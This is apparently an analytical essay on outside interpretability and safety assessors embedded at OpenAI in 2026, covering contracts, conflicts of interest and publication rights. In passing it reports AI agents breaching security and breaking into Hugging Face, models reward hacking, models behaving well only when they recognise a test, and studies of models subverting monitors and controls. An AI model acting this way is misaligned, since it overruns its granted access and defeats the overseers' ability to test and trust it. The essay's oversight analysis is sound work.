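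Much of that cost would recur with every new base model, but it may not recur with every fine-tuned version, because Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses the neurons' existing functions. A provider could then describe a popular open model's neurons once, sell the descriptions to many companies that adapt the model, and check only the neurons that changed.

However, it is hard for a company to keep descriptions of open models exclusive. Transluce released its descriptions for free, Goodfire later put an atlas of Qwen's neurons online, and anyone with enough money can run a general-purpose agent on public weights. Goodfire would have more to sell if its agents described neurons better or more cheaply than a customer's own agents could, but nobody outside the company has tested whether they do.

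Private models offer a better market because only their owners can grant access to the neurons and no free atlas exists. Reward-hacking probes also suit developers who train such models, since each training run can produce new ways of cheating. OpenAI is one such developer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took particular interest in Cammarata's work while the two companies were discussing an acquisition or partnership.

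## Interpretability vendors inside a frontier lab, November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and METR would send staff to work inside the company. Apollo Research and METR test AI models for dangerous behaviour. News also broke that day that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

### The acquisition talks

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* traces the talks to the summer, when OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times.

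OpenAI and Goodfire did not reach a deal, reportedly because Goodfire thought it could be more valuable without one (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). An independent Goodfire can sell to several AI developers. OpenAI's rivals would have little reason to let an OpenAI subsidiary look inside their models, and one of them, Anthropic, had already invested in Goodfire.

The price was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation, and equal to a year's subscriptions for more than 400,000 Silico users. Nanda had guessed that no lab would pay more than about $25 million for a training technique it could rediscover. That amount isn't directly comparable to the price, because buying the company would also have given OpenAI its researchers and software and kept both from competitors. But the LessWrong critic who said that a lab could buy Goodfire had described a real possibility.

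### The four agreements

In September 2026, after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why external evaluators wanted this access. Until recently, they had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company that built it, long before release. How much damage it does depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model it runs.

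OpenAI's agreements with Goodfire and Transluce are very different. The table's details on Goodfire come from OpenAI's description of the work, as Mowshowitz quotes it, and those on Transluce come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Monitor and debug training runs, and work on alignment | Review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
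| Access | Model internals, through Goodfire's platform | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Length | No end date given | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | No price given | None, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| First readers | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI, which sees the report before release |
| Publication | Findings as the work progresses | A report on released models only, with possible redactions |

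Goodfire calls its work "model forensics". The work resembles what the company had been doing for other customers, with its researchers joining the customer's team as they did at Prima Mente. It also fits what McGrath had said he might sell to the largest labs, which included monitoring tools. But OpenAI's researchers will decide how to use the findings, and they could choose the riskier course of training a model against Goodfire's probes.

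Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's evaluations detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its staff can read the raw written reasoning of OpenAI's models, including at least one that is for internal use only, and can run some of their own tools. Most of the material is text, which suits Docent better than Transluce's methods for decoding activations.

Relying on text could be a limitation in this job. A model may behave well in an evaluation only because it recognises the test. Anthropic had used natural language autoencoders to find signs of this in seven evaluations where Claude never mentioned being tested. A reviewer who reads only transcripts would probably miss such cases.

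Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them. The team will check whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

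METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and set its own priorities within that run.

### Vendor or assessor?

OpenAI called all four organisations embedded assessors, but Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. A customer pays a vendor to improve a model, while an assessor has to judge whether the model, or the company's way of managing it, is good enough, and must be free to tell the public if it isn't.

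OpenAI's wording supports him. Apollo is to test falsifiable claims, such as that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. Goodfire, by contrast, has tasks to carry out, and it reports its findings mainly to the researchers responsible for the models it examines.

This could still be very good for safety. If Goodfire's staff find a fault during a training run, OpenAI can fix it before finishing the model, whereas a public report might appear months later. A company hired to debug models has good reason to tell its customer about bugs. The conflict of interest arises when outsiders treat the vendor's public statements as evidence that the customer's models are safe.

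Goodfire has a lot of money at stake in its relationship with OpenAI. Its research contracts can reach seven figures, and a sale of the company would be worth far more. If publishing a harsh finding lowered the chance of a future $5 billion sale by one percentage point, the expected cost to Goodfire's shareholders would be $50 million, more than five times any seven-figure contract.

Mowshowitz invites readers to judge the motives of Goodfire's leaders by the company's refusal to sell. The refusal is weak evidence that they are not working towards a sale, because a company can also turn down a buyer in the hope of a higher price later.

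Anthropic's investment in Goodfire creates a conflict in the other direction, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and could benefit if Goodfire published damaging findings or passed on OpenAI's technical secrets. Nothing suggests that Goodfire would do this, but OpenAI has reason to limit what Goodfire's staff can take away.

Rules about payment deal with only part of the problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that no payment depended on the results. This protects the assessor's fee for the current job, but an assessor may also want to be hired again.

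Transluce takes no fee, which makes its position simpler, but it still depends on OpenAI for access and future work. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. The two plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, and OpenAI could respond to a critical report by making that assessment smaller. Transluce partly addresses this by publishing what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so that an unreasonable refusal does some harm to OpenAI's reputation.

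An assessor could avoid this dependence if someone other than the developer chose the assessor and guaranteed its access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that experts are concerned that OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own reviewers. Some of the experts said that without agreed standards or legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

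### What the assessors may publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's summary of the Reuters report, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information.

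The final terms are better than the ones OpenAI used before. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, an assessor needed its written approval to publish anything, and both the assessor's own work and the contract terms counted as OpenAI's confidential information. Transluce has now published the main terms of its agreement and has editorial control over its report. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce can say publicly if this affected its conclusions. Apollo's terms also rule out redactions whose only purpose is to hide an unfavourable finding.

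OpenAI has been less flexible about unreleased models. The 2025 contracts treated every result from these models as confidential, including results from particular versions and snapshots. Transluce likewise cannot publish results about internal-only models, although outsiders had wanted embedded assessments largely because of the risks that arise before release. Transluce will give its complete findings, including those it cannot publish, to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

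Redactions are a particular problem for interpretability because the evidence is often secret. Suppose Goodfire found that a probe for cheating was active throughout a training run. To judge this, outsiders would want to see the training tasks, the passages that activated the probe and its rate of false alarms on honest runs. OpenAI might reasonably regard the tasks and passages as trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources, who knew about past dealings with the labs, said that such overlap between secrets and evidence about risk can lead to arguments and redactions.

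Anyone who downloads Goodfire's free SAE for Llama can work out the width of the model's residual stream from it. Meta had already published that figure, but releasing an SAE for a closed model would reveal a design detail that its developer may want to hide.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, refers to "responsible disclosure periods", a term from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually keep it private until the owner has had time to fix it. Such a delay makes sense if an assessor finds a way for models to get around a monitor, but less sense if the assessor finds that a released model deceives its users, who would want to know immediately.

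OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period usually stops people who have seen one company's secrets from going straight to work on a competitor's systems. Reuters reported that the labs and evaluators had discussed a related rule barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

Such a rule would be easy to follow if it applied to individuals, since Goodfire could send different researchers to different customers. A rule covering whole organisations would stop Goodfire from selling to several labs at once, the main commercial advantage of staying independent. It would also cause trouble for METR, which published an assessment of Anthropic earlier in November.

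Another idea was for lab employees to observe the embedded teams. This might prevent leaks, but it could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to the assessors.

Conflict-of-interest disclosures would help readers judge Goodfire's findings if they covered acquisition talks as well as shareholdings. Goodfire itself announced Anthropic's investment in 2025, but the public learned of the talks with OpenAI from journalists.

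### Criticism of the access

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers considered the programme far weaker than what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees are useful because they "tell you what you're missing".

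Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. This might deter an employee who is worried about a manager's decision from coming forward. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

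OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

These criticisms apply less to Goodfire's work, because debugging a training run mostly requires the model, its activations and the training data, and the engineers will usually want to help. OpenAI has more reason to restrict the candid conversations and internal messages needed to assess whether the company ignores warnings.

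Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had chosen credible partners and acted voluntarily. He also thought it clearly fell short of Altman's commitment, and worried that OpenAI was retreating from that commitment. He hoped the pilots would lead to fuller access.

Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo said that its terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive conclusion.

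A small pilot is a reasonable start, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. Transluce can already escalate a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the oversight committee. But its staff will be at OpenAI for only six weeks, and Transluce would need another agreement to examine a problem that appears in the next training run.

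### Who can look inside which models

When Ember opened in 2024, outsiders could use it to look inside two Llama models, but they had no comparable access to OpenAI's models. By December 2026, OpenAI had agreed to let Goodfire examine the internals of its models with Goodfire's own platform, and had agreed to narrower investigations by three other organisations. Everyone else still got only the output that OpenAI chose to return.

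The public still has tools for open-weight models without Ember. Anyone can download Goodfire's Llama SAEs, search features on Neuronpedia or consult the atlas of Qwen's neurons. Because Ai2's Olmo models are fully open, an academic group with enough computing power can trace their unwanted behaviors to individual training examples, much as Goodfire might do for OpenAI. Other groups can then check the result.

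Research on open models can't fully replace access to closed ones. Researchers generally have to retrain a probe for each new model, which requires access to that model. Some failures may also appear only in the largest training runs or in how a particular company uses its agents. But Goodfire found plenty of reward hacking in three capable open models, so outsiders can study at least some of the same problems without OpenAI's permission.

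Goodfire could make its work at OpenAI easier to check by publishing each method with a version that runs on an open model, including the code, training examples and error rates. Outsiders could then test whether the method works, and would have to trust Goodfire only about what it found at OpenAI. OpenAI would not have to reveal its training data or model designs, but it might still object if the method gave it an advantage over competitors. Goodfire might also prefer to keep its best methods for paying customers.
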